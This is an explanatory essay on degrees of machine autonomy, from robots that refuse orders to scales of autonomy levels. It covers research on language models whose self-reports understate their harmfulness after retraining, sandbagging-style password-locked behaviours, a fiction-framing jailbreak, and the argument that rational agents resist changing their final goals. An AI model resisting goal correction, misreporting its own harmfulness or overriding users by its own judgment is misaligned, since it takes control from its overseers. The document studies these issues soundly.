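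Five participants did five tasks in each condition, then answered eleven questions about the robot, including how well it had followed commands, whether it had made independent decisions and how autonomous it was. Scheutz and Crowell found no significant effects when they analysed the ratings by question and condition. When they analysed them by participant and condition, they found that participants differed in their average ratings (*F*(4, 90) = 2.949, *p* = 0.024) and in which condition they rated more highly (*F*(3, 90) = 2.774, *p* = 0.046). They cautiously concluded that people might differ in how they perceive a robot's independent decisions.

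Five people answering eleven questions about two conditions would give 110 ratings, but the published figures are consistent with only 99. One participant's ratings for one condition were apparently missing, so only four people can be compared across conditions. Even if all four had preferred the same robot, that would happen by chance one time in eight. The lack of a main effect is therefore almost no evidence that autonomy makes no difference. The interaction is also weak evidence, because the analysis treats one person's eleven answers as independent and pools questions about different things, such as ease of use and obedience. A study of this size is too small to show whether people in general accept a robot that stops taking orders, though it can show that the set-up works and that reactions may vary enough to justify a larger experiment.

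Schermerhorn and Scheutz repeated the task with ten students, who directed a simulated robot on a screen that they believed was real. Each student did three four-minute runs with an autonomous robot and three with one that only obeyed. The autonomous robot helped them transmit their data in an average of 2.6 of the three runs, compared with 0.8 for the obedient one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students agreed much more strongly that the autonomous robot made its own decisions (7.8 against 3.8). Nine of the ten gave the autonomous robot orders that it refused, yet they rated the two robots almost equally for disobedience (4.6 and 4.7).

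Participants may have forgiven the robot's refusals because it explained them, for example by apologising and mentioning its search for a transmission location. They may also simply have liked the robot that succeeded. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned a further test with a robot whose independent decisions harm the team, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

The robot's decision to disobey was simpler than it sounds. Each goal's priority was its importance, meaning benefit minus cost, multiplied by its urgency, which rose steadily with time for every goal except obedience. Obedience had a constant priority of (1,800 − 600) × 0.5 = 600. Transmitting had an importance of 1,800 − 200 = 1,600 and an urgency that climbed from 0 to 0.46 over 240 seconds, so it overtook obedience when

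1,600 × 0.46 × *t*/240 = 600, or *t* ≈ 196 seconds.

This agrees with the 195 seconds that Schermerhorn and Scheutz report. They say the search for a transmission point took over after 150 seconds, but the same calculation gives about 190, so one of the published settings for that search is probably a misprint. Because they held benefits and costs constant, when the robot disobeyed depended on how much time had passed and whether the job was already done. The experimenters had in effect given the robot a second order that took effect later.

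### Refusing an order

Refusing a command does not by itself show much autonomy. A lorry's speed limiter prevents the driver from going faster however hard they press the pedal, but it makes no decisions. Dorais and colleagues held that a rover needs a higher level of autonomy to override a harmful command than to obey every command. This seems right when the rover has to recognise the harm for itself. For example, if an astronaut steering the rover by hand is about to tip it over, the rover has to predict the effect of her command before it can reject it.

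Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that designers should build the ability to disobey into machines that work with people. Machines now judge some matters better than their users do, so a strictly obedient machine contributes less than it could and will sometimes carry out an order that defeats the user's purpose. Mirsky's model for such a machine is the guide dog, which refuses to step into the road if a car is coming. The machine needs what Mirsky calls a *persistent mission*, a set of objectives that outlasts any one command.

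Mirsky describes the process in five steps, developed earlier with Peter Stone. A guide robot would hold a standing objective, such as keeping its handler safe, and work out the handler's current objective. It would infer how the handler plans to get there and check that plan against both objectives. If it found a conflict, it would mediate by proposing another plan, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the command. Suppose the handler asks for a left turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler cannot manage. A robot that considered only the command would turn left, but one that had inferred the route could immediately suggest another way to reach the destination.

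Mirsky argues that a machine can really disobey its user even if its developers programmed the refusal, though some people object that this is not disobedience. Her argument is a good one if autonomy is a relation, as both Huber and Castelfranchi maintain. But while the guide robot gains autonomy from its handler over the route, its concern for safety still comes from its makers. A justified refusal of this kind therefore increases its autonomy over means but not over ends. On Mirsky's scale of autonomy levels, only the top level involves ends, and disobedience there would mean rejecting the mission itself.

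Disobedience also carries risks, several of which Mirsky acknowledges. People already get language models to ignore their safety rules by presenting a harmful request as fiction, and a machine that can override instructions might be manipulated into overriding its safeguards. A correct refusal may still reduce trust if the person doesn't understand it. Mirsky therefore recommends starting with fully cooperative settings, clearly defined limits and designers who keep ultimate control.

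Clear limits are hard to write, though. Mirsky gives the example that a robot moving among people should always avoid collisions, but criticises strict collision avoidance in the same paper, because a nurse may need to touch a delivery robot to take medicine from it. If the robot has to decide which contact is acceptable, its designers have restored some of the discretion the limit was meant to remove.

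### Asking what an order means

An agent that stops to ask a question seems less autonomous than one that carries on, and by the first criterion it is, because the answer is direct help. The answer also makes the directive more specific, which leaves the agent less discretion for the rest of the task. But deciding whether to ask also takes discretion, and an agent that asks well may receive more abstract orders. Dorais and colleagues noted that a rover that calls on a person for help is easier to design than one that handles every situation alone.

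When a request is incomplete, language-model agents often do not ask for the missing details. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tests research agents on such requests and sorts their responses into three kinds: the agent asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing that anything is missing. The request leaves the agent the same discretion in all three cases. An agent that states its assumption uses that discretion and lets the user object. An agent that does not notice the gap may produce the same answer, but it does so without considering alternatives.

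Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to ask clarifying questions either questioned every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They instead trained models with two rewards. The first teaches a model how to ask, and depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. The second teaches it when to ask, and depends on whether the request was ambiguous.

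The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of its judgement. In tests of *CLEAT* (2026), another training method, agents that asked about incomplete instructions at similar rates differed substantially in how accurately they judged when to ask. The agent trained with CLEAT asked questions about 85.6 per cent of the incomplete instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed in about 84 per cent of all cases, including those where the instructions were already complete.

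Whether an agent asks for clarification depends on both the model and its *harness*, the software that assembles the model's context and runs its tools. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested combinations of models and harnesses on tasks with missing or ambiguous information, and found that the same change to a harness could make one model succeed more often and another less often.

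## Having goals of one's own

The most demanding criterion of autonomy is that an agent has goals of its own. An agent that asks its user what an order means is still working towards the user's goal. Writers disagree about what would make a goal the agent's own. It might depend on where the goal came from, whether outsiders can still change it, whether the agent can change it, or whether the agent regards it as its own.

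### Coffee cups and motivated robots

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, define three classes, each a subset of the one before. An *object* is anything with attributes (perceivable features) and a set of actions it can perform. An *agent* is an object with at least one goal. An *autonomous agent* is an agent with at least one *motivation*, a desire or preference that can lead it to generate goals and that affects how it pursues them.

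This use of "agent" is much wider than usual, because the thing need not sense anything or even contain a goal. A coffee cup on a shelf is only an object. When someone fills it, it becomes her agent, because it serves her goal of storing coffee. It would also be her agent if she used it as a paperweight, and it becomes an object again when nobody has a use for it. People may disagree about whether a cup is currently an agent. A waiter who finds a half-full cup of tea will leave it if he thinks it is storing a customer's drink and clear it away if he thinks nobody wants it.

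The cup gets all its goals from other agents, and Luck and d'Inverno introduce motivations to explain where such goals begin. Slightly filled out, their argument runs as follows:

1. A thing is an agent only if it serves some goal.
2. An agent either adopts a goal from another agent or generates it.
3. If all agents adopted all their goals from others, every goal would have come from an earlier agent, and so on without end.
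4. Chains of adoption do have a beginning.
5. So some agents generate goals.
6. If an agent generated each of its goals from a further goal, the same question would arise about the further goal.
7. So some agents generate goals from something that is not a goal and does not derive from one, namely a motivation.

Greed is an example of a motivation. It can give an agent a reason to adopt the goal of robbing a bank, but it does not itself describe any state of the world.

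The argument shows that goals must start somewhere, but a machine's goals could all start with its designer, just as the cup's goal starts with the coffee drinker. Luck and d'Inverno accept this for ordinary programs, which they regard as agents of autonomous programmers.

But they think a robot could qualify. They imagine one on a car production line with motivations of achievement (fitting tyres), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot normally generates goals of attaching tyres to cars. If its power runs low, it may replace these with the goal of recharging, and if it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing. They call this robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its surroundings and nobody imposes them.

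Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, add that each motivation has a strength that may vary. Suppose the robot's achievement motivation has a constant strength of 5 and its hunger has a strength of 10 × (1 − *c*), where *c* is the battery's charge as a fraction of full. Hunger then overtakes achievement when the charge falls below half, and the robot goes to recharge. Schermerhorn and Scheutz's robot gave obedience a lower priority through nearly the same mechanism.

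A robot vacuum also does nearly the same thing when it stops cleaning to return to its dock. If the tyre-fitting robot has goals of its own, the vacuum seems to have them too. The tyre-fitting robot's "hunger" also looks like an ordinary goal, since a charged battery is a state of the world, and its "achievement" looks very much like the factory's order to fit tyres. The robot decides for itself only which of these aims to serve at a given moment.

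Luck and colleagues treat independence as a matter of degree but goal generation as all or nothing, though they mention in passing that goal generation might also come in degrees. The vacuum suggests that it does, since the machine generates the goal of recharging but not the goal that recharging serves, which is keeping the floor clean.

### Filters against outside influence

Huber objects to judging autonomy by motivations because outsiders might dominate them completely, and this objection applies directly to the tyre-fitting robot. Its owners could redefine "achievement" every morning, as fitting tyres on Monday and painting doors on Tuesday, and the robot would generate new goals to match. Luck and d'Inverno partly concede this in a second, shorter paper, *Autonomy*. They hold that, by definition, nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside, but that designers can choose motivations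 that constrain and guide it from within. The robot's owners would then not need to give it orders.

Castelfranchi proposed a *double filter* to protect an agent against such influence. The agent accepts incoming information as a belief only if it judges the information relevant and credible. Outsiders can then affect the agent's goals only through its beliefs. The agent also adopts someone else's goal only if doing so serves a goal it already has. For example, a stranger might tell a delivery robot to take a parcel to another address. The robot first decides whether to believe that the stranger is the customer. If it believes this, it adopts the goal of delivering to the new address because doing so serves its existing goal of satisfying customers.

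Castelfranchi emphasised that beliefs are not negotiable, a principle he named after Pascal. The stranger could offer the robot money to change its route, but no bribe or threat could make it believe that he is the customer. He could still deceive it with a forged receipt, so the filter depends on how well the robot judges evidence. The filter also does not test the goals the robot already has. If its maker installed the goal of satisfying customers, every goal that passes the filter will serve the maker's purpose.

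### Counting the layers

Huber turned the idea of separation from outside influence into a number. He was writing about BDI agents, programs that store their beliefs, their desires (or goals) and their intentions (the plans they have committed themselves to) in separate structures. He measured such an agent's goal autonomy, *λ*, by counting the layers of reasoning and representation between an outside influence and the agent's goals. If there are several routes, the shortest one counts:

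*λ* = min(*λ*₁, *λ*₂, …, *λ*ₙ)

A value of 0 means outsiders can write goals directly into the agent, and an infinite value means they cannot influence its goals at all. Huber thought an agent this closed in every respect would probably be "completely sociopathic".

Suppose a household robot accepts requests by voice or from a phone app. A speech recogniser turns a spoken request into text, and another program checks the text against the household's rules before adding a goal to the robot's list. The voice route has two processes and one intermediate representation, so it scores 3. The app route has one process, a program that turns a tap into a goal, so it scores 1. The robot's goal autonomy is min(3, 1) = 1, and it rises to 3 if the owner deletes the app.

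Huber's own example, an agent architecture called JAM, gives the same result. New goals can enter JAM through its ordinary plans, through plans for choosing among plans, or through the Observer, an optional routine that runs on every cycle and can create goals from incoming messages. These routes score 3, 3 and 1, so JAM's goal autonomy is 1, or 3 without the Observer. But Huber also gives each of the two longer routes a count of 9 if one includes every step JAM takes to select and execute a plan. The score therefore depends on how finely one divides the process.

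Useless layers can raise the score too. Suppose the owner adds to the voice route a program that approves every request and passes it on as a new kind of record. This adds one process and one representation, so the route's score goes from 3 to 5. Ten such programs would bring it to 23, although the owner could still make the robot do exactly the same things as before. Huber saw this problem and called layers added only to raise the score "gratuitous". He counted a layer of reasoning because it gives the agent a chance to reject what comes in, so it would be better to count only layers that would stop or change some request the others let through.

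A layer that accepts or rejects requests adds to an agent's self-government only if it decides by the agent's own beliefs and goals, as Castelfranchi's filter does. A layer that rejected half of all requests at random would make a robot harder to control but no better at governing itself.

The layer count also doesn't account for who chose an agent's first goals. It measures only how well the agent resists influence after it starts running. JAM reads its first goals from a text file that its programmer wrote, and Huber counts these as internal. By the same reasoning, a thermostat whose manufacturer set it to 20 °C and sealed the dial has infinite goal autonomy, because nobody can now change its goal.

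### Would a rational agent change its final goal?

The sealed thermostat can't change its goal either. Many writers on the long-term risks of AI think that a perfectly rational agent would be able to change its final goal but would never want to. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls their reasoning the "finality argument" and finds it in the work of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, among others:

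1. A rational agent judges every possible action by how well it would serve the agent's current final goal.
2. Changing its final goal is one of the actions it could take.
3. If it changed the goal, it would stop pursuing the old one, which would make the old one less likely to come about.
4. So a rational agent will not change its final goal.

In many AI systems, the final goal is a *utility function*, which scores every possible outcome. In Bostrom's illustration, the makers of a superintelligent machine tell it to produce paper clips, and it converts the entire universe into them.

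The third step isn't always true. If the owner will scrap the paper-clip machine unless it accepts a new goal of running a stationery factory, accepting may lead to more paper clips than refusing. The argument therefore supports only a strong tendency to keep a final goal.

Totschnig considers two obvious objections to the argument and finds neither conclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their ultimate aims, for instance by giving up a political cause for their family. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left people with competing drives, so they never had a single final goal. The second is that it seems stupid never to reconsider one's goal. Defenders reply that this is a human standard, which a machine need not share.

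Totschnig's own objections concern the connection between an agent's goals and its understanding of the world. One is about meaning, and draws on the philosopher Steve Petersen's question of whether an object still counts as a paper clip if the machine has used up all the paper and everyone who could clip it. An exact technical definition wouldn't settle every such question, because technical terms rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. An agent whose goal mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to decide what to do when it learned that phlogiston doesn't exist. Totschnig argues that an agent reinterprets its goal as it learns, in ways its makers cannot predict, and so in practice determines for itself what the goal is.

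This is a good reason to doubt that the makers would keep control, but it is less clear that the agent would have a goal of its own. The rover that has to decide which images are "interesting" also interprets a goal, and it is exercising discretion as long as it is still trying to work out what the order means.

Totschnig's other objection, which he considers incontrovertible, is about validity. He argues that an artificial intelligence with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that there is reason to pursue a goal only because of some value behind it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised.

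Totschnig's argument is vulnerable because it needs the further premise that seeing a goal as groundless gives any intelligent agent a reason to drop it. Defenders of the finality argument would deny this premise. A paper-clip machine might fully understand that people justify goals by appeal to values, and correctly predict that they would find its own goal groundless, yet still judge every action by the number of paper clips.

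Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, disagrees with both sides. She points out that no real agent can predict the effects of its actions perfectly, so one might alter its utility function by mistake. Real agents may also settle for an action that is good enough, or prefer a safe option to one with a higher expected score. An agent that reasons in these ways might even change its utility function on purpose. She also doubts that a fixed final goal rules out full autonomy. An AI that served humanity by taking up and dropping many shorter-term goals would seem fully autonomous to many people, even if it could never stop serving humanity.

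Dennis's point about mistakes is of little help in understanding autonomy, since a goal that an agent acquires through a miscalculation is no more its own than one it acquires through a power surge. But her doubt about fixed goals seems right. A mother who could never stop caring about her children isn't pursuing someone else's goal just because she can't give it up. The ability to change a goal is evidence that an agent governs itself, but it can't be all that makes a goal the agent's own.

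### Goals with the wrong history

Whether a goal is an agent's own may depend on how the agent came to have it. The philosopher Alfred Mele argued for this with a story that *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) applies to machines. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many other things more, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now loves her long days in the office and, on reflection, fully approves of her new life. Ann and Beth now have the same values and would reach the same conclusions about them, yet Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous.

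Hakli and Mäkelä allow that engineers could one day give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that the robot would still resemble Beth more than Ann, because engineers would have given it the values it reflects with. Learning would not solve the problem, because the robot would need something to motivate its learning, such as a *reward function* (a rule that scores the results of its actions), and somebody has to program that too.

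Unlike Beth, whose brainwashers overrode her earlier values, a new robot has no values to override. Mele's account also covers this case. He calls an attitude *compelled* if the agent cannot get rid of it or greatly weaken it, and did not arrange this itself. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with such attitudes already in place, and he counts them as compelled even though the devil overrode nothing. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot's reward function is a compelled attitude.

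The standard reply is that people did not choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters, not whether outside factors determined the result. They describe a man who adopts the values of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he questions these values, gives up almost all of them and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could abandon its programming in the same way.

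The concession that compulsion does not need an intelligent agent as its source weakens this answer. If so, evolution can compel people just as engineers compel robots, and people do have attitudes that they did not choose and cannot shed, such as an aversion to pain. The mercenary himself presumably changed his life because of a concern for others that he never decided to have. The remaining difference between him and the robot is how many of his values he could revise, which is a matter of degree and might change as engineers build different robots.

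In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) also rejects the comparison between designed agents and manipulated people, and argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. How hard it would be to build a responsible agent depends on the theory. The argument from history still shows that an agent's approval of its goals is not enough to make them its own, since Beth approves of hers.

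### What it means to call a goal "mine"

A *self-ascribed goal* is one that an agent represents or reports as its own, rather than one that observers ascribe to it from its behaviour. The term can refer to three things. An agent *represents* a goal if something inside it stands for a state of affairs and steers its behaviour towards that state. It *reports* a goal if it produces a statement such as "I want to recharge". It *endorses* a goal if it would approve of the goal on reflection. The hierarchical model of human autonomy requires endorsement, though Gerald Dworkin's version, which Hakli and Mäkelä quote, also lets a person change the desires she rejects.

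| Case | Represented | Reported | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A JAM agent with "recharge" among its goals and no way to talk about them | Yes | No | No |
| A doll with a recording of "I want a hug" | No | Yes | No |
| A person who admits she wants to overeat but wishes she didn't | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beth after the brainwashing, if someone asks her | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Beth meets all three conditions, but Mele holds that her goal is still not authentically hers. The doll meets only the condition that is easiest for an observer to check. Language models can produce statements about their goals on any subject and in any style, so an observer needs to ask whether anything in the model corresponds to those statements.

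### Whether models' reports match their behaviour

Some evidence suggests that language models' reports about themselves can be informative. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained language models on examples of a behaviour, such as writing insecure code or making risky decisions, without describing the behaviour. The models could then describe it themselves. One trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

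The effect does not seem to need an elaborate self-image. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to a model's weights, was enough to produce it, and that adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity could reproduce it fully. The representations involved were specific to one domain, which suggests that the effect comes from narrow associations rather than a general ability to examine oneself.

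*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tests whether models' descriptions of themselves still match their behaviour after it changes twice. The researchers trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in ways unrelated to trivia or code. They then retrained each model on correct answers or secure code. At every stage, they measured how harmful its responses were to 320 provocative prompts, asked what it would prefer to do in various situations, and had it rate itself on scales such as harmless to harmful.

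Across all 15 versions of the models, harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with stated intentions and 0.79 with self-ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both measures. Average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.07 in the original models to 0.71 after training on wrong trivia, and the rate of harmful stated intentions rose from 0 to 0.92.

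The models' self-reports were much less accurate after the retraining. Stated harmful intentions fell to 0.09 in the trivia models and self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14, but measured harmfulness fell only to 0.43. An observer relying on these reports would have thought the repair was nearly complete. The largest model recovered well, from 0.80 to 0.18, and the problem was mainly in the two smaller ones. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten responses to each provocative prompt.

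A simpler explanation for the high correlations than self-knowledge is that the training may have taught the models to answer everything as a villain would, including questions about themselves. Their stated intentions would then match their behaviour even if the models had no access to facts about it. The experiment also bears on Mele's idea of attitudes that an agent cannot shed. A few hundred examples changed these models' dispositions, but people chose those examples, rather than the models themselves.

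In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) set a harder test by asking models to predict in which situations they would behave in a certain way. They tested twelve models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and misusing tools. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated how well its predictions correlated with its behaviour.

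| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answers about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
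| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general, and other models' answers about themselves did at least as well. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Models given only a description of the situation estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour as 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those of AI agents in general. Meta's Llama 3.3 predicted that it would give in to objections 0 per cent of the time in every subject. Larger and newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge, although the data cannot exclude a small one.

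The two studies are compatible. Vaugrante and colleagues compared a model before and after a drastic change in its character, while Blandfort and Pawar compared the same model across different situations. A model might correctly report that it has become harmful without being able to predict when it will do harm.

A result by Felix Binder and colleagues, described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, is harder to reconcile with the negative findings. Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had trained on records of that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the results differ because the models had to predict different things. A feature of one response may be present in the computation that produces it, but no single computation contains the rate at which a model does something across hundreds of situations. If they are right,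 models should find it especially hard to report their goals, because a goal is a lasting tendency that appears across many situations.

Training might improve models' reports about themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at narrow predictions, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tries to avoid this problem with a separate add-on. It trains many copies of a model to have known behaviours, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. It then freezes those changes, trains one add-on to make all the copies describe what they learned, and tests the add-on on copies it has not encountered. Success would show that the disposition can be detected in the model, but not that the model would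 have reported it without the add-on.

### Planting a thought

An agent's report of its own goal would be better evidence if it depended on the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this dependence at Anthropic by directly changing models' internal states. He recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "dust" produced in a model, subtracted the average pattern for other words, and added the result to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

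At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own output. None of Anthropic's publicly released models in the study reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, which suggests they did not simply push it towards agreement.

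Most trials failed, however. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Even in the successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected an injection and named it correctly. He warns that the model may have made up the rest, such as its descriptions of how the thought felt. He tested only models from 2025 and earlier, and the more capable ones did better, which suggests that the ability may grow.

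Lindsey also tested what a model treats as its own intention. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as though the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said it was an accident, but if he also injected the concept of bread into its activity from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. Its answer depended on its internal state, as an introspective report should, but was wrong about where the word came from. Like Beth, the model claimed as its own something that another person had planted.

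### Why a prompted "I want" is weak evidence

If someone asks a language model what it wants and it answers "I want to be free", the answer is weak evidence that it has that goal. The question prompts a sentence of that form, and the model has learned from a lot of text in which people and fictional machines say what they want. Lindsey points out that models have been trained on many demonstrations of introspection, so they can imitate it whether or not they can introspect. A model's wording may also come from the training that shaped its manner as an assistant, or from a role the user gave it earlier in the conversation.

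How much a statement should change an observer's mind depends on how much likelier the model is to make it if it has the goal than if it does not:

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement | goal) ÷ P(statement | no goal)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has some goal. If the model would claim to have the goal 90 per cent of the time when it has it, and 85 per cent when it does not, the claim should raise the observer's estimate only to about 10.5 per cent.

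By comparison, Opus 4.1 detected about 20 per cent of injections and gave no false alarms in 100 trials. Even if its true false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, about the highest plausible rate given that record, a report of an injected thought would raise the probability of an injection from 10 per cent to about 43 per cent. The result is informative because Lindsey knew when he had injected something and could count false alarms. Nobody has comparable trials in which it is known whether a model wants to be free.

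The phrasing of the question also affects the model's answers. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it answered yes in 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 responses with an injection suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

One way to test a model's claim that it wants something is to ask the same model what AI systems in general want, a control borrowed from Blandfort and Pawar. If the answers match, the claim probably reflects what the model has learned about AI rather than anything particular to itself. Statements that no user directly asked for also call for caution, including the dramatic ones that agents have posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, because an operator's instructions may have prompted them.

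## Turning the criteria into levels

An agent can meet each of the three criteria to different degrees, so engineers and regulators have tried to sort machines into numbered levels of autonomy. Nearly all their scales grade the first criterion, the absence of direct help, and many also consider discretion to some extent. But the scales count different kinds of help, so the same agent can be at different levels on different scales.

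### Undersea vehicles, cars and washing machines

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, described ten ways a person and a computer can share a decision. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then informs the person always, only on request, or only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

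Most of these steps reduce the person's part in the decision, but the steps from 7 to 9 only reduce how much the computer reports. A computer at level 9 does the same work as one at level 7, with equally little help.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore set a separate level for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital monitor, for example, may collect and analyse a patient's heart rate, while a nurse chooses and gives the treatment. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, since automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. It is uncertain whether such models predict what happens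 in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to comments by Kaber, agreed with him that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

The best-known levels are for cars. Under *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineers' association SAE International, a system's level depends on five criteria: whether it controls either steering or speed, whether it controls both at once, whether it also watches the road and responds to events there, whether it copes if something fails, and whether it works only in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic.

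At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 system steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready, although the system still works only in certain conditions. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a human driver could.

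The level applies to the feature that is switched on, so one car may be at Level 4 on a motorway and Level 0 in a town. It also depends on the role the designers intended each party to have. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control manages the speed is still the driver of a Level 1 system, and nobody could work out the level just by watching the car. SAE International's levels don't cover choosing a destination or when to travel, so even a Level 5 car doesn't make those choices. SAE International also advises against calling these systems "autonomous".

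Cars all do much the same job, which makes them easier to grade than robots in general. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, set out the results of 17 workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored to find a scheme for unmanned vehicles of every kind. They pointed out that a washing machine needs nobody during a wash, yet this alone doesn't make it highly autonomous. The scheme therefore has three axes:

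- *Human independence* is how far the machine senses, plans and acts without people. One measure of it is the share of a mission that the machine plans and executes itself.
- *Mission complexity* rises with tight deadlines, the need to work with others, and uncertain information.
- *Environmental difficulty* rises with rough terrain, poor visibility and radio interference, among other things.

Huang and colleagues use "level of autonomy" only for the first axis, independence, and treat the other two as context. The washing machine can then score high on independence, as long as its low scores for mission and environment are reported with it. The lowest point of the whole scheme is remote control of a simple task in a simple place. In the middle, a machine relies on its operator for about half of its input, and at the top it completes the most complex missions without help.

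In *Standardizing Measurements of Autonomy in the Artificially Intelligent* (2007), Hudson and Reeker hoped for a standard that would let anyone classify artificial agents. But researchers did not agree on what to measure. Antsaklis, for instance, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, would grade a system by its ability to achieve goals under uncertainty, whatever means it uses. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, in War on the Rocks, complained that writers often present levels of autonomy but rarely agree on them.

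### Scales for AI agents

Three scales for AI agents published in 2025 approach the problem differently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent by the role its design gives the user, who may be a person or another AI agent. They take a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States and show how a single agent, with the same model and tools, could handle it at each of five levels.

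At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work, though the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further. The user can comment and request changes but may not be able to take control.

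At level 4 the user is an *approver*, and the agent involves her only when it gets stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 she is an *observer* who can read the agent's logs and shut it down in an emergency but cannot otherwise affect what it does.

Discretion also increases along this scale. A level 3 agent may ask the user what she wants from the final report, whereas a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks her to confirm it. The range of tools an agent can use matters much less. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision, and they count it as highly autonomous.

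Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the driving levels to agents in general. Their scale depends on how many tasks an agent can do without its *principal*, the person or group that directs it. Counting tasks suits cars better than agents in general, because driving has a short, fixed list of subtasks. An assistant that may receive any request has no such list, so it is unclear what "the majority of tasks" would be. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the work, as it does with Huber's count of layers.

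Mirsky also started from the driving levels but focused more on how a machine and a person share decisions. Her examples run from a grammar checker that only suggests corrections (level 1) to a digital agronomist that manages planting, irrigation and harvesting without human oversight (level 5). The examples in between are a robot vacuum, a surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls a surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding, and a warehouse robot that supervisors can override.

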